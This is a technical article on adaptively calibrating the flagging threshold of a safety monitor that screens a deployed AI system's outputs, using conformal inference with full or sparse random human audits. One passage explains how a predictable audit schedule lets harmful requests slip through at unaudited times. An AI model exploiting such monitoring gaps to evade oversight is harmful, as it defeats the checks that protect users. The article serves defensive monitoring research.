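# Calibrating a deployed AI system's flagging threshold online from sparse human audits: which long-run coverage guarantees survive

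## What is being calibrated, and what counts as an error?

Companies that offer AI systems to the public often place an automatic check between the system and its users. The check gives each output a score that estimates how likely it is to be faulty, and holds back outputs that score above a threshold. Calibration means choosing this threshold so that a stated error rate holds, and online calibration means adjusting it continually while the system is in use.

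Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, built such a check for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A second model estimated the probability that the text so far was safe, and the monitor raised an alarm once that estimate fell below a fixed threshold. On mathematical problems and on conversations with harmful content, this simple design was competitive with more elaborate statistical tests. Its performance depended heavily on the quality of the estimate. The monitor caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset with a scoring model trained for the task, but fewer than 80% in another with a general safety model. The researchers set the threshold beforehand, from examples with known verdicts. They note that once a system is running, its operators no longer have an expert verdict on every output.

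Consider a company whose AI assistant answers customers' questions and produces 100,000 outputs over some weeks. Each output t receives a suspicion score s_t between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that a fault is more likely. The system flags the output when s_t ≥ τ_t, where τ_t is the threshold, so lowering the threshold flags more outputs. It withholds flagged outputs or sends them to a reviewer, and releases the rest to customers. A miss is a faulty output that the system released, and m_t is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The company wants misses to make up at most α = 1% of all outputs in the long run, which allows 1,000 misses in 100,000 outputs.

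An audit is a human check of a released output. A_t is 1 if a person audits output t and 0 if not, and p_t is the probability of that audit, fixed before anyone knows the verdict. Staff have time for 1,000 audits, and reviews of flagged outputs do not count toward that limit.

Suppose that 3,000 of the outputs are faulty and that the threshold flags 5,000 outputs, including 2,000 of the faulty ones. The remaining 1,000 faults are misses, so the system is exactly on target, but nobody at the company can see this. If the auditors draw their 1,000 outputs at random from the 95,000 released ones, p_t is about 1.05%. They can expect to find ten or eleven misses, and the company will have no record of the other 990 or so.

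### Conformal prediction for one new case

The method for setting the threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that works with any model. It replaces the model's single guess with a prediction set, a collection of answers that should contain the true one with probability at least 1 − α. Statisticians call that probability coverage, and a miscoverage occurs when the set leaves out the true answer. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), a textbook on the subject, starts from a version called split conformal prediction, which needs only a trained model and some past cases not used in training.

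For example, a model might forecast how many minutes a repair will last, with 999 past repairs of known duration as its calibration set. Each past repair has a conformal score, a number that is large when the true answer fits the model badly. Here the score is the gap between the forecast and the actual duration. The cutoff is the gap at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, when the gaps are sorted from smallest to largest and n is the size of the calibration set. With α = 1%, that is the 990th smallest gap. If it equals 40 minutes, the prediction set for the next repair is every duration within 40 minutes of the forecast.

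The argument for coverage assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the cases, including the new one, is equally likely. With 999 known gaps and one still to come, the new gap is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it falls among the 990 smallest with probability 990/1,000. That happens exactly when it is no larger than the 990th smallest of the known gaps, which is the condition for the true duration to lie in the set. (Ties can only raise coverage.) The "+1" accounts for the new case. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021), which introduced ACI, omits it from the formula, and this makes coverage slightly low. With 1,000 calibration cases, coverage is 990/1,001, or 98.9%.

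This argument does not depend on the quality of the model. A poor model has large gaps and therefore wide prediction sets, but the same coverage. The calibration set can also be small, but a 1% error target requires at least 99 cases. With fewer, the required position falls past the end of the sorted list, and the only valid prediction set is the one that contains every possible answer.

Exchangeability is weaker than independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, although each card changes the odds for the next. A deployed assistant can easily violate exchangeability, because customers bring new kinds of questions and the company updates the model. ACI avoids the need for this assumption by lowering the threshold after a miss and raising it slightly otherwise.

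### From prediction sets to flags

The flagging rule can be written exactly as a prediction set. Each output has one of two labels, "sound" or "faulty". The label "sound" always has a conformal score of 0, and "faulty" has a score of 1 − s_t, which is low when suspicion is high. For a cut-off q between 0 and 1, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at most q. It therefore always contains "sound", and it contains "faulty" when 1 − s_t ≤ q, or equivalently s_t ≥ 1 − q. Setting τ_t = 1 − q gives the flagging rule.

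A released output therefore has the prediction set {sound}, and a flagged output has {sound, faulty}. The flagged output's set contains both labels, so it always includes the true one. The released output's set omits the true label only when the output is faulty. Miscoverage is thus the same event as a miss, and m_t is the miscoverage variable that Gibbs and Candès call err_t.

The calibration procedure also applies here. Suppose 30 of 999 checked outputs are faulty. The 969 sound outputs have a conformal score of 0, so the 990th smallest score belongs to the 21st most suspicious faulty output. That output's suspicion score becomes the threshold. Nine faulty outputs fall below it, just under 1% of the 999.

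Others have used the same construction for a model that may decline to answer. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) let a language model abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold, and they count a loss of 1 only when it gives a wrong answer. The appendix of *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) describes the scheme using sets. When confidence is below the threshold, the set contains both the model's answer and the option "Abstain".

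The parallel with ordinary conformal prediction fails when the cut-off q falls below every possible score. In conformal prediction the prediction set is then empty and miscoverage is certain, whereas a flagging system that releases every output misses only when an output is faulty. If fewer than 1% of outputs are faulty, the miss rate stays under the target however the threshold moves. Results that keep miscoverage close to α from above and below therefore give only an upper bound on the miss rate in flagging.

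### Three error rates

"The system misses 1%" can mean three things, depending on the denominator. The table compares the running example with two other situations, each with 100,000 outputs and 1,000 misses.

| Situation | Faulty | Flagged | Released | Misses | Misses per output | Misses per faulty output | Faults per released output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 3,000 | 5,000 | 95,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 33.3% | 1.05% |
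| Few faults, no flags | 1,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Many faults, heavy flagging | 20,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 2.5% |

ACI and the methods that build on it control the first rate, misses per output. We use "miss rate" alone to mean this rate, and we name the rate when a method controls a different one.

The miss rate, or misses per output, equals the share of outputs that are faulty times the share of faults that go unflagged. In the running example, that is 3% times one third, or 1%. If the share of faulty outputs doubled to 6% and the threshold still let a third of them through, the miss rate would double to 2%, even though the detector was no worse. This dependence on the share of faulty outputs is one reason to keep adjusting the threshold. It also makes a good miss rate weak evidence about a detector. In the second row of the table, the system is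 on target even though it catches no faults.

The second rate, misses per faulty output, measures how well the system catches faults. Schirmer and colleagues call it the missed detection risk. In conformal prediction it corresponds to label-conditional coverage, meaning coverage among cases with a given true label. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to obtain this coverage by calibrating each label only on past cases with that label. A 1% target for the second rate requires at least 99 known faults. If 3% of outputs are faulty, 1,000 random checks would find about 30 faults, and finding 99 would take about 3,300 checks.

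The third rate matters to the customer, who sees only released outputs. Bai and Jin (2026) compare it with the first in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*. Their marginal deployment risk corresponds to misses per output, and their selective deployment risk to the expected share of faults among released outputs. They recommend the marginal version for keeping harm within a fixed limit, but warn that a system can meet that limit while releasing few and comparatively risky cases, as in the table's last row. The selective version suits uses where each released output must be trustworthy, such as machine-written radiology reports that clinicians will act on.

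Controlling the third rate is harder. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) traces the difficulty to the denominator, the number of released outputs, which is random. The threshold also changes the denominator, so lowering the threshold can raise the rate. Suppose that a lower threshold in the running example flags another 10,000 outputs, all of them sound. Misses per output stay at 1%, but faults per released output rise from 1.05% to 1.18%. Conformal methods for the first rate require that lowering the threshold never raises the number of misses in a given batch, which is always true.

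### What happens to flagged outputs

This accounting makes the strong assumption that a flagged output causes no harm, either because the system withholds it or because the reviewer judges it correctly. If reviewers in the running example approved a tenth of the 2,000 flagged faults, another 200 faults would reach customers. The true miss rate would then be 1.2%, but the recorded rate would still be 1%.

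It also puts no penalty on unnecessary flags. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that always abstaining gives zero loss, so they look for the threshold with the fewest abstentions among those that meet the target. In the running example, a system that ignored the suspicion scores and flagged two outputs in three at random would also let through about 1,000 of the 3,000 faults, but it would flag some 66,700 outputs, while the scored system flags 5,000. Judging a system therefore requires the number of flags as well as the guarantee on misses.

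### Four kinds of guarantee

Two methods can both guarantee "at most 1% misses" but fail in different ways. In split conformal prediction, the 1% is an average over both the new case and the draw of the calibration set, and an unlucky calibration set can still yield a threshold that is too high for every later output. For independent cases without tied scores, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of the resulting coverage. With 999 calibration cases and a 1% target, the true miscoverage rate averages 1%, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. If only the average is known, the rate could be as high as 20% for one calibration set in twenty. This bound follows from Markov's inequality, which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues apply to this case.

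A high-probability guarantee limits that bad luck directly by keeping the true rate at or below α for all but a chosen fraction δ of calibration sets. Exchangeability is no longer enough, and the usual proofs require independent cases. The threshold also has to be set more cautiously. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues put the safety margin at the order of 1/n for control in expectation and 1/√n for standard confidence intervals. With 1,000 labelled outputs, those margins are 0.1 and 3.2 percentage points, up to constants, compared with a target of 1%. As expected, in the mathematical tests of Schirmer and colleagues, the monitor with the high-probability guarantee caught fewer wrong solutions than the one with control in expectation.

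Some results hold only in the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues state one for an online rule that moves its cut-off in ever smaller steps: if the data are independent draws from a fixed source and the scoring stabilizes, the chance of covering the next case converges to 1 − α. The theorem does not bound how long this takes, so a company with 100,000 outputs cannot tell from it whether that is enough to bring the chance close to 1 − α.

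ACI's guarantee is pathwise, meaning that it holds on every possible run. It doesn't involve probability, so the outputs may come from a changing source or an adversary. The gap between the average miss rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of outputs so far. The guarantee covers only the average over the run, not any single output. It must also hold when the audits are unlucky. In the running example, 1,000 random audits would find none of the 1,000 misses in about one run in 40,000.

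## How does adaptive conformal inference keep its promise when every output is checked?

Suppose for now that a person checks every released output and gives a verdict before the system handles the next one. A few lines of addition then prove ACI's pathwise guarantee. Gibbs and Candès wrote the argument for prediction sets, and half of it also applies to flagging.

### The original rule

ACI replaces the target α in the split conformal cut-off with a working level α_t, which changes after every case:

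α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 for a miscoverage and 0 otherwise, and the step size γ is a small positive number. After a miscoverage, the working level drops by γ(1 − α) and the next set is wider. After a covered case, the level rises by γα and the next set is slightly narrower. With a 10% miscoverage target, the drop is nine times the rise, so the level stays steady only if about one case in ten is a miscoverage.

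The formula can move α_t below 0 or above 1, so Gibbs and Candès define the set as every possible answer when α_t is below 0 and as the empty set when α_t is above 1. They prove that α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. A single update moves α_t by less than γ, so α_t can pass 0 or 1 by less than γ before the next update moves it back. When α_t is below 0, the set contains every answer and cannot miscover, so the next update raises α_t. When α_t is above 1, the empty set always miscovers, so the next update lowers it.

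The bound on coverage comes from adding up the first T updates. The intermediate levels cancel, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and what remains is

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ × (sum of α − err_t over the first T cases).

Rearranging shows that the average of err_t minus α equals (α_1 − α_{T+1})/(γT). Because α_{T+1} lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the absolute difference is at most (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ)/(γT). No step uses probability, so the guarantee is pathwise.

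Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on daily stock prices, with a 90% coverage target and γ = 0.005. A standard volatility model used about five years of past prices to forecast each day's squared return. They measured coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days. When they held the level fixed, coverage strayed far from 90%, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With ACI, coverage stayed within the range that independent errors at a 10% rate would produce. They picked the four stocks in their main figure because the fixed level failed on them, but ACI did well on all twelve they examined.

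The theorem does not explain this success. Two working levels can differ by as much as 1 + 2γ, so over a 500-day window the proof guarantees only that the coverage error is at most 1.01/(0.005 × 500), or about 40 percentage points. The good results also depended on the conformal score, which divided each forecast error by the forecast. Without that division, coverage varied much more at the same step size.

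### The same rule for a flagging threshold

Suspicion scores already lie between 0 and 1, so a flagging system can apply the update directly to its threshold:

τ_{t+1} = τ_t + γ(α − m_t)

With α = 1% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the threshold by 0.00495 and any other output raises it by 0.00005, so it takes 99 outputs without a miss to offset one miss.

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) call this direct version quantile tracking in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*. They write it for the cut-off q_t, which rises after an error, and substituting τ_t = 1 − q_t gives the formula above. They also show that ACI is a special case of quantile tracking in which each new score is first converted to its rank among the past ones. That conversion requires the conformal scores of past cases, and therefore their true answers. Direct quantile tracking needs much less data because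 it uses only m_t, which is 0 for a flagged output even without a check.

The guarantee for flagging can be proved in four lines. Let M_T be the number of misses among the first T outputs, and let the starting threshold τ_1 lie between 0 and 1.

1. Adding up the first T updates gives τ_{T+1} = τ_1 + γ(αT − M_T).
2. Solving for the average miss rate gives M_T/T = α + (τ_1 − τ_{T+1})/(γT).
3. The threshold always stays above −γ. If τ_t ≤ 0, the system flags every output, because no score is below 0. It can miss nothing, so the threshold rises. If τ_t > 0, one update lowers it by at most γ(1 − α), which leaves it above −γ.
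4. Replacing τ_{T+1} in line 2 with −γ gives M_T/T ≤ α + (τ_1 + γ)/(γT).

With τ_1 = 0.5 and γ = 0.005, the last term is 101/T. The average miss rate can exceed the 1% target by up to about 1 percentage point after 10,000 outputs and 0.1 points after 100,000. In the running example, the system misses at most 1,101 faults. The limit of 101 extra misses is the same for a run of any length. Each miss above the allowance lowers the threshold by 0.005, so the first 100 take it from 0.5 to 0, and the last one accounts for the threshold overshooting 0.

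An operator can also use Line 1 to calculate from the current threshold how far the number of misses is above or below the target. A threshold of 0.2 means there have been (0.5 − 0.2)/0.005 = 60 more misses so far than the target allows.

No better bound is possible without further assumptions. Suppose the first 102 outputs are all faulty and all score 0 on the detector. The threshold is still slightly above 0 after 101 misses, so the system releases all 102, and the formula's limit is 102.02 misses. A lower starting threshold reduces this early risk but flags more outputs. Starting from 0, the system would need 10,000 outputs without a miss to reach a threshold of 0.5.

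The guarantee also holds for a useless detector. If every output scored 0 and 3% were faulty, the rule would alternate between flagging everything and releasing everything. It would keep misses near 1% by flagging about two thirds of all outputs, as many as the random flagging described earlier.

*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) proves the same one-sided bound for decisions in general, such as choosing a robot's path among pedestrians. The proof requires a safe setting of the control variable, meaning that whenever the variable stays at or below that setting for K steps, the average loss over those steps does not exceed the target. If the safe setting is 0, the bound is α + (τ_1/γ + K)/T. Flagging everything meets this condition in a single step, so K = 1.

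Their version also allows for imperfect reviewers. Suppose the company counts a fault as a miss if a reviewer approves it by mistake, and reviewers who receive every output approve at most one fault in any 100 in a row. Then K = 100, and the slack grows from 101/T to 200/T. But the company would need a way to discover the reviewers' mistakes, because the update has to include them.

### Why the target is only an upper limit

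The other half of Gibbs and Candès's lemma relies on the empty set, which has no counterpart in flagging. So if faults are rarer than α, the threshold can drift upward without limit.

Suppose that only 500 of the 100,000 outputs are faulty. Even if the system misses all of them, by line 1, the final threshold is 0.5 + 0.005 × (1,000 − 500) = 3.0. If the share of faulty outputs then jumps to 5%, the threshold falls by an average of 0.0002 per output, so it takes about 10,000 outputs to fall to 1. During that time the system flags nothing and releases about 500 faulty outputs. Missed faults still make up only 0.9% of all 110,000 outputs, so the guarantee holds throughout this period.

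### Capping the threshold at 1 and clipping it at 0

An operator can prevent this drift by capping the threshold at 1, so that τ_{t+1} is the smaller of 1 and τ_t + γ(α − m_t). The cap can only lower the new threshold, so line 1 becomes an inequality, τ_{T+1} ≤ τ_1 + γ(αT − M_T), and the average miss rate is at most α + (τ_1 − τ_{T+1})/(γT). The threshold still stays above −γ by the same argument, so the final bound does not change.

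The cap also extends the guarantee to every stretch of the run. Each stretch starts from a threshold of at most 1, so any L consecutive outputs contain at most αL + (1 + γ)/γ = αL + 201 misses. In the example above, the threshold would stay at 1 until the first miss of the bad period, then begin to fall. However, the cap prevents the system from carrying unused misses forward, so its long-run miss rate may end below the target, with more flags than the target requires.

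Clipping the threshold at 0 can also break the guarantee. A negative threshold flags the same outputs as a threshold of 0, but its value records misses that the system has yet to make up for. Suppose the detector gives every output a score of 0, and every output is faulty. With clipping, the system flags one output at threshold 0, the threshold rises to 0.00005, and the system releases the next output, which returns the threshold to 0. This cycle repeats, so half of all outputs are misses. Without clipping, the miss takes the threshold to −0.0049, and the system flags the next 99 outputs before it releases another, so the miss rate is exactly 1%. Clipping also fails on less extreme streams. If 3% of outputs were faulty and all scores were 0, the clipped rule would miss about 2.9% of outputs.

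Each clip raises the threshold by an amount that no m_t accounts for. These amounts do not cancel in the telescoping sum, and their total can grow in proportion to T.

*SPLICE* (2026), a paper on a system for filling gaps in time series, makes this mistake in its appendix. It states the ACI bound for a working level confined between 0.001 and 0.999, but its proof adds up the updates as if the limits never changed them. At a level of 0.001, the prediction set still leaves out answers with unusually large scores. If each new score exceeded all earlier ones, every set would miscover while the level stayed at 0.001. The error undermines the stated guarantee but doesn't affect the measured coverage, which was 93–95% against a 95% target.

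Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, faced the same problem with several forecasts that must stay in order, such as a 50% quantile that must not exceed the 60% quantile. They prove that moving the forecasts back into order after each update, and making the next update from those adjusted forecasts, can ruin their long-run accuracy. Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback*, give a similar warning for systems that receive results only for the options they choose.

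To fix this, Ding and colleagues propose storing one threshold and acting on another. A flagging system would store −0.0049, give the software a threshold of 0, observe m_t, and apply the update to the stored value. Both thresholds flag the same outputs, so all four lines of the proof hold for the stored one.

The remedy works only if every update at the edge of the permitted range points back inside, a condition called inward flow. The condition holds at a threshold of 0 because the system can't miss any faults there. If managers forbade thresholds below 0.1, faults with lower scores would still reach customers. The stored value could then fall forever, and the proof would give no bound.

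### Choosing the step size

The table shows the effect of the step size for τ_1 = 0.5 and α = 1%.

| Step size γ | Drop after a miss | Rise otherwise | Extra misses allowed | Miss-rate limit, 10,000 outputs | Miss-rate limit, 100,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.000495 | 0.000005 | 1,001 | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.005 | 0.00495 | 0.00005 | 101 | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.0495 | 0.0005 | 11 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
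| 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.005 | 2 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Larger steps always improve the bound, but with a step size of 0.5, a single miss can lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.005, where the system flags almost everything. With a step size of 100, the system would flag the next 99 outputs after a miss, whatever their scores. That would keep misses near 1% by counting outputs, with hardly any use of the detector.

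Gibbs and Candès found that when the step size γ is too small, ACI behaves much like a method with a fixed level. They chose γ = 0.005 because the level then moved fairly smoothly but still followed changes in the data. In a simplified model of a changing source, they also bounded the error at a single time step. The γ that minimizes this bound is proportional to the square root of the average change in the ideal level from one time step to the next. An operator rarely knows that average, so the result is less useful for choosing an exact γ than for showing that faster change calls for a larger one.

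With a constant step, the threshold never settles, even when the data are stable. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that, for independent cases from a fixed source, constant steps make the chance of covering the next case return to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. Steps that shrink over time can avoid this. The proof does not establish how common these extremes are. With γ = 0.005, a fall from 0.5 to 0 requires about 100 misses beyond the allowance, so for a company with 100,000 outputs, the smaller, constant movement around the best threshold is the larger concern.

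Some of this movement is unavoidable for any method with such a tight long-run guarantee. Suppose an ideal threshold gave every output exactly a 1% chance of being a miss. The number of misses in 100,000 outputs would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 31. The standard deviation grows with the square root of T, while ACI's limit on extra misses stays at 101. After about a million outputs, the standard deviation reaches that limit, and ACI has to keep departing from the ideal threshold to stay within it.

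In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) worked out the exact trade-off between guaranteeing long-run coverage on every sequence and staying close to the target on stable data. They consider methods that keep average miscoverage within a constant times T^(−β) of the target α on every sequence, where β lies between 0 and 1. For stable data, they measure the gap between the chance of miscoverage and α at each step, then sum the gaps over all T steps. The smallest total that any such method can guarantee is of order T^max(1/2, β). Split conformal prediction achieves order √T but has no guarantee if the source changes. Adding a long-run guarantee therefore doesn't worsen this rate as long as β is at most 1/2. For constant-step ACI, β is 1, so the total grows in proportion to T and the average gap per step doesn't shrink to zero.

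Their result is less restrictive for a flagging system, which needs only the upper limit on errors. When the limits above and below the target differ, the looser one determines how well a method can settle down on stable data. A method could therefore, in principle, hold misses tightly below the upper limit and still settle down when the data are stable. Gui and colleagues attain the best rate by running split conformal prediction and overriding it only when the error count would otherwise break its limits.

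### Where the proof needs every verdict

The argument that the threshold stays above −γ requires no human checks. When τ_t ≤ 0, the system flags everything, so m_t = 0 by the definition of a miss. Lines 2 and 4 are algebra. Line 1 depends on the human verdicts, because the sum of the updates contains M_T, the count of all misses. Line 1 holds only if every update used the correct m_t. If a faulty output goes out unseen and the system records m_t = 0, the threshold rises by 0.00005 when it should have fallen by 0.00495, and the sum omits that miss.

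Gibbs and Candès note that their method is specific to settings where the true answer becomes known after every case. In the running example, the 5,000 flagged outputs automatically count as zeros, but someone must check each of the other 95,000, and the company has enough staff to check only 1,000.

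## What survives when a random fraction of outputs is audited?

A company that audits a random share of its outputs can estimate how many misses it did not see. If every released output has a 1% chance of an audit, each audited miss represents about 100 misses. This method is called inverse-probability weighting, or the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. With this correction, ACI still limits the expected miss rate (the average over the random choice of audits), but it no longer guarantees the same limit for every run.

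### The weighted update

The new rule replaces m_t with its weighted estimate:

τ_{t+1} = τ_t + γ(α − m_t A_t/p_t)

The fraction is 1/p_t when an audit finds a miss and 0 otherwise, so the company can compute it without knowing m_t for unaudited outputs.

Suppose software in the running example selects each released output for audit with probability 1%. With 95,000 released outputs, the company can expect 950 audits, with a standard deviation of about 31, so it will usually stay within its limit of 1,000. With γ = 0.0005, each audited miss lowers the threshold by almost 0.05, and every other output raises it by 0.000005. Over 100,000 outputs, the small increases add up to 0.5, which ten audited misses cancel. At a 1% audit rate, those ten represent 1,000 misses, the maximum allowed under the target.

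The proof follows the same four lines as the proof for the fully checked stream. As before, M_T is the number of misses among the first T outputs, and τ_1 lies between 0 and 1. E is the expected value over the audit draws, and p_min is the smallest audit probability the company uses.

1. Given everything that happened before the draw, A_t is 1 with probability p_t. The expected value of m_t A_t/p_t is therefore p_t × m_t/p_t = m_t.
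2. Adding up the first T updates and averaging over the draws gives E[τ_{T+1}] = τ_1 + γ(αT − E[M_T]).
3. The threshold always stays above −γ/p_min. The earlier argument still applies, except that one update can now lower the threshold by almost γ/p_min.
4. Replacing the threshold in line 2 with −γ/p_min and solving for the miss rate gives E[M_T]/T ≤ α + τ_1/(γT) + 1/(p_min T).

When p_min is 1, this is the earlier bound. Capping the threshold at 1 remains safe.

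### What the audit draw must not depend on

Line 1 is the step that relies on how the company draws its audits. It requires the draw to be independent of whether an output is faulty, given what the company had recorded beforehand. Two outputs with the same record must have the same chance of being audited, even if only one is faulty.

The audit probability may depend on that record. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (Hou, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a small local processor solves equations approximately and sometimes sends one to a larger computer for the exact answer. The chance of sending an equation rises with the size of the local processor's prediction set, so exact answers arrive more often when the local processor is less certain. A company could likewise audit outputs with high suspicion scores more often, as long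 as it divides by the probability it actually used. Because the bound depends on p_min, one very small audit probability can loosen it for the whole run.

The bound still holds if the stream of outputs reacts to the past, because line 1 needs only the next draw to be unpredictable. For example, customers might notice that the system has become lenient and send it harder questions, or an attacker might track every earlier threshold and audit. Some related guarantees are narrower. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that must choose at each step between issuing a prediction set and asking for the true answer, and proves a coverage guarantee for streams fixed in advance.

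The guarantee can fail if someone can predict which outputs will be audited. Suppose the company audits every hundredth output. It still checks 1% of them, but anyone who knows the schedule can submit harmful requests at other times. The auditors then find nothing, the threshold keeps rising, and the true miss rate can approach 99%. The company can prevent this by choosing which outputs to audit with random numbers that stay secret until after each output is released.

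Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (Tu and Giesecke, 2026) proves that observed data alone cannot determine coverage at the steps where the true answer never arrives. The paper's method adjusts its working level only when an answer arrives, and its long-run guarantee assumes that answers are missing completely at random. In an audit, the company can make its assumption true by design, because it controls the random draw and knows each output's probability of being audited, rather than having to guess it.

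### Audits set the clock

Suppose that p is the same for all released outputs. Two quantities then make the bound easier to read. One is g = γ/p, which is roughly how far the threshold drops after an audited miss. The other is N = pT, the expected number of audits if the system released everything. The slack above the target, τ_1/(γT) + 1/(pT), becomes

(τ_1 + g)/(gN).

Increasing the number of outputs T now tightens the limit only to the extent that it brings more audits. A company that audits 1% of 100,000 outputs has the same slack as one that checks all of its 1,000 outputs and lowers its threshold by g after each miss.

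The table shows the slack for N = 1,000, p = 1%, τ_1 = 0.5 and α = 1%.

| Drop per audited miss, g | Step size γ | Total rise over 100,000 outputs without an audited miss | Slack, percentage points | Limit on expected miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 10.1 | 11.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 5 | 0.2 | 1.2% |

The first row keeps the cautious drop of 0.005 from the fully checked system, where the limit was 101 misses above the allowance. With random audits, the limit is 101 *audited* misses above the allowance. Each audited miss represents 100 misses, so the limit becomes 10,100. Only 3,000 outputs in the running example are faulty, so this bound gives no protection. A drop of 0.05 lowers the limit to 2,100 misses, which is better than releasing all 3,000 faulty outputs but still twice the target.

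The last row keeps the original step size of γ = 0.005 and has the tightest limit. But the first audited miss moves the threshold from 0.5 almost to 0, and the threshold then takes about 10,000 outputs to climb back. A system that meets its target should have only about ten audited misses in the whole run, so the company has to choose between a large change in the threshold after each miss and a loose guarantee.

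When the threshold is near 0, an audited miss can lower it to almost −g. The threshold then rises by γα per output, so the system flags everything for the next g/(γα) = 1/(pα) outputs. A smaller step does not shorten this period, because the step size cancels out. With p and α both at 1%, the period lasts 10,000 outputs, a tenth of the run. It is this long because each audited miss counts as 100 misses, and a 1% target allows 100 misses per 10,000 outputs.

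### Intermittent quantile tracking

The weighted rule comes from robotics, where a robot learns a task from human demonstrations and a person corrects it only now and then. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, needed prediction intervals for the person's actions that would adapt to these occasional corrections. Their method, intermittent quantile tracking, adjusts the conformal cut-off q_t, which rises after an error:

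q_{t+1} = q_t + (γ_t/p_t)(err_t − α) obs_t

Here obs_t is 1 if the true answer arrives and 0 otherwise, and the step size γ_t may change over time. This cut-off doesn't move when no answer arrives, whereas the flagging rule above raises the threshold a little after every output, but the expected movement is the same. To use the robotics version for flagging, a company would have to treat each flagged output as observed with probability 1, since it knows that m_t = 0. Otherwise a threshold that fell to 0 would never move again, because the system would release nothing for the auditors to check.

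Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Amazon and Google share prices and on electricity data, with a 90% coverage target. In the hardest setting, the true value arrived with probability p = 0.1 at each time step. They compared the weighted rule with a version that does not divide by p, and scaled all step sizes by the largest recent score. The table shows their results for Amazon, using a simple model that forecasts each price from the previous three. Results are averaged over five random choices of which true values arrive.

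| Base step | Unweighted: coverage | Unweighted: average interval size | Weighted: coverage | Weighted: average interval size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.3% | 47.5 | 93.7% | 425.4 |
| 0.1 | 87.6% | 16.9 | 90.3% | 47.5 |
| 0.01 | 69.0% | 9.4 | 87.6% | 16.9 |

Several entries appear twice because, with a constant p of 0.1, dividing by p is the same as using a base step ten times as large, so the weighted rule with a base step of 0.1 is identical to the unweighted rule with a base step of 1. These experiments therefore test the choice of step size. They cannot show whether weighting corrects for unequal chances of observation, which is its purpose when p_t varies.

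The results fit the audit-clock analysis when read as a test of step size. The unweighted rule with a base step of 0.01 covered 87.0% when the true value arrived 90% of the time, 84.6% when it arrived half the time, and 69.0% when it arrived a tenth of the time. The steps were the same size in all three cases, but there were fewer of them when the true value arrived less often. Coverage fell much further with a less suitable forecasting model. When a transformer, a type of neural network, forecast Google's price at p = 0.1, coverage was 23.4% and the longest unbroken run of errors averaged 873 steps. The weighted rule with a base step of 0.1 did well, with coverage between 89.9% and 92.9% for all four forecasting models on all three datasets.

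The running example is harder than any of these tests. With a 10% error target and p = 0.1, about one time step in 100 produces an observed error. The running example has a 1% miss target and a 1% audit rate, so only one output in 10,000 produces an audited miss.

### Adding prior knowledge about the scores

An operator often has some idea of the right threshold before the first audit. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) adds this knowledge to the weighted rule. The operator supplies a prior distribution, which is a guess at how the scores are spread between 0 and their maximum B. The method then applies the weighted update on a transformed scale and converts the result back into a threshold.

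On the transformed scale, a cut-off r has the value F(r) + σr, up to a constant, where F(r) is the share of scores below r under the prior and σ is a small positive number that the operator chooses. A step of a given size on this scale moves the cut-off further where scores are rarer under the prior. The cut-off therefore crosses nearly empty regions quickly and moves in finer steps where a small change affects many cases.

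For a step size η_t that stays constant or shrinks, Wang and colleagues prove that the expected miscoverage rate differs from α by at most

(1/(Tη_T)) × (LB + Lη_1/(μ p_min)).

The constants L and μ are upper and lower limits on the slope of the transformed scale. With no prior and an ordinary scale, both equal 1, and a constant step η gives a bound of B/(ηT) + 1/(p_min T). This is the flagging bound with the full score range B in place of the starting threshold τ_1.

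A sharply peaked prior can make the formula's limit much larger, but most of the increase comes from the method of proof. If B = 1, σ = 1 and the prior density ranges from 0 to 9, L can be 10 while μ is 1, which makes the limit ten times as large. On the transformed scale, the update is an addition and the range from 0 to B has length 1 + σB. Applying the threshold argument directly on that scale gives a limit of (1 + σB)/(ηT) + 1/(p_min T) for a constant step. In this example, only the first term grows, and it doubles.

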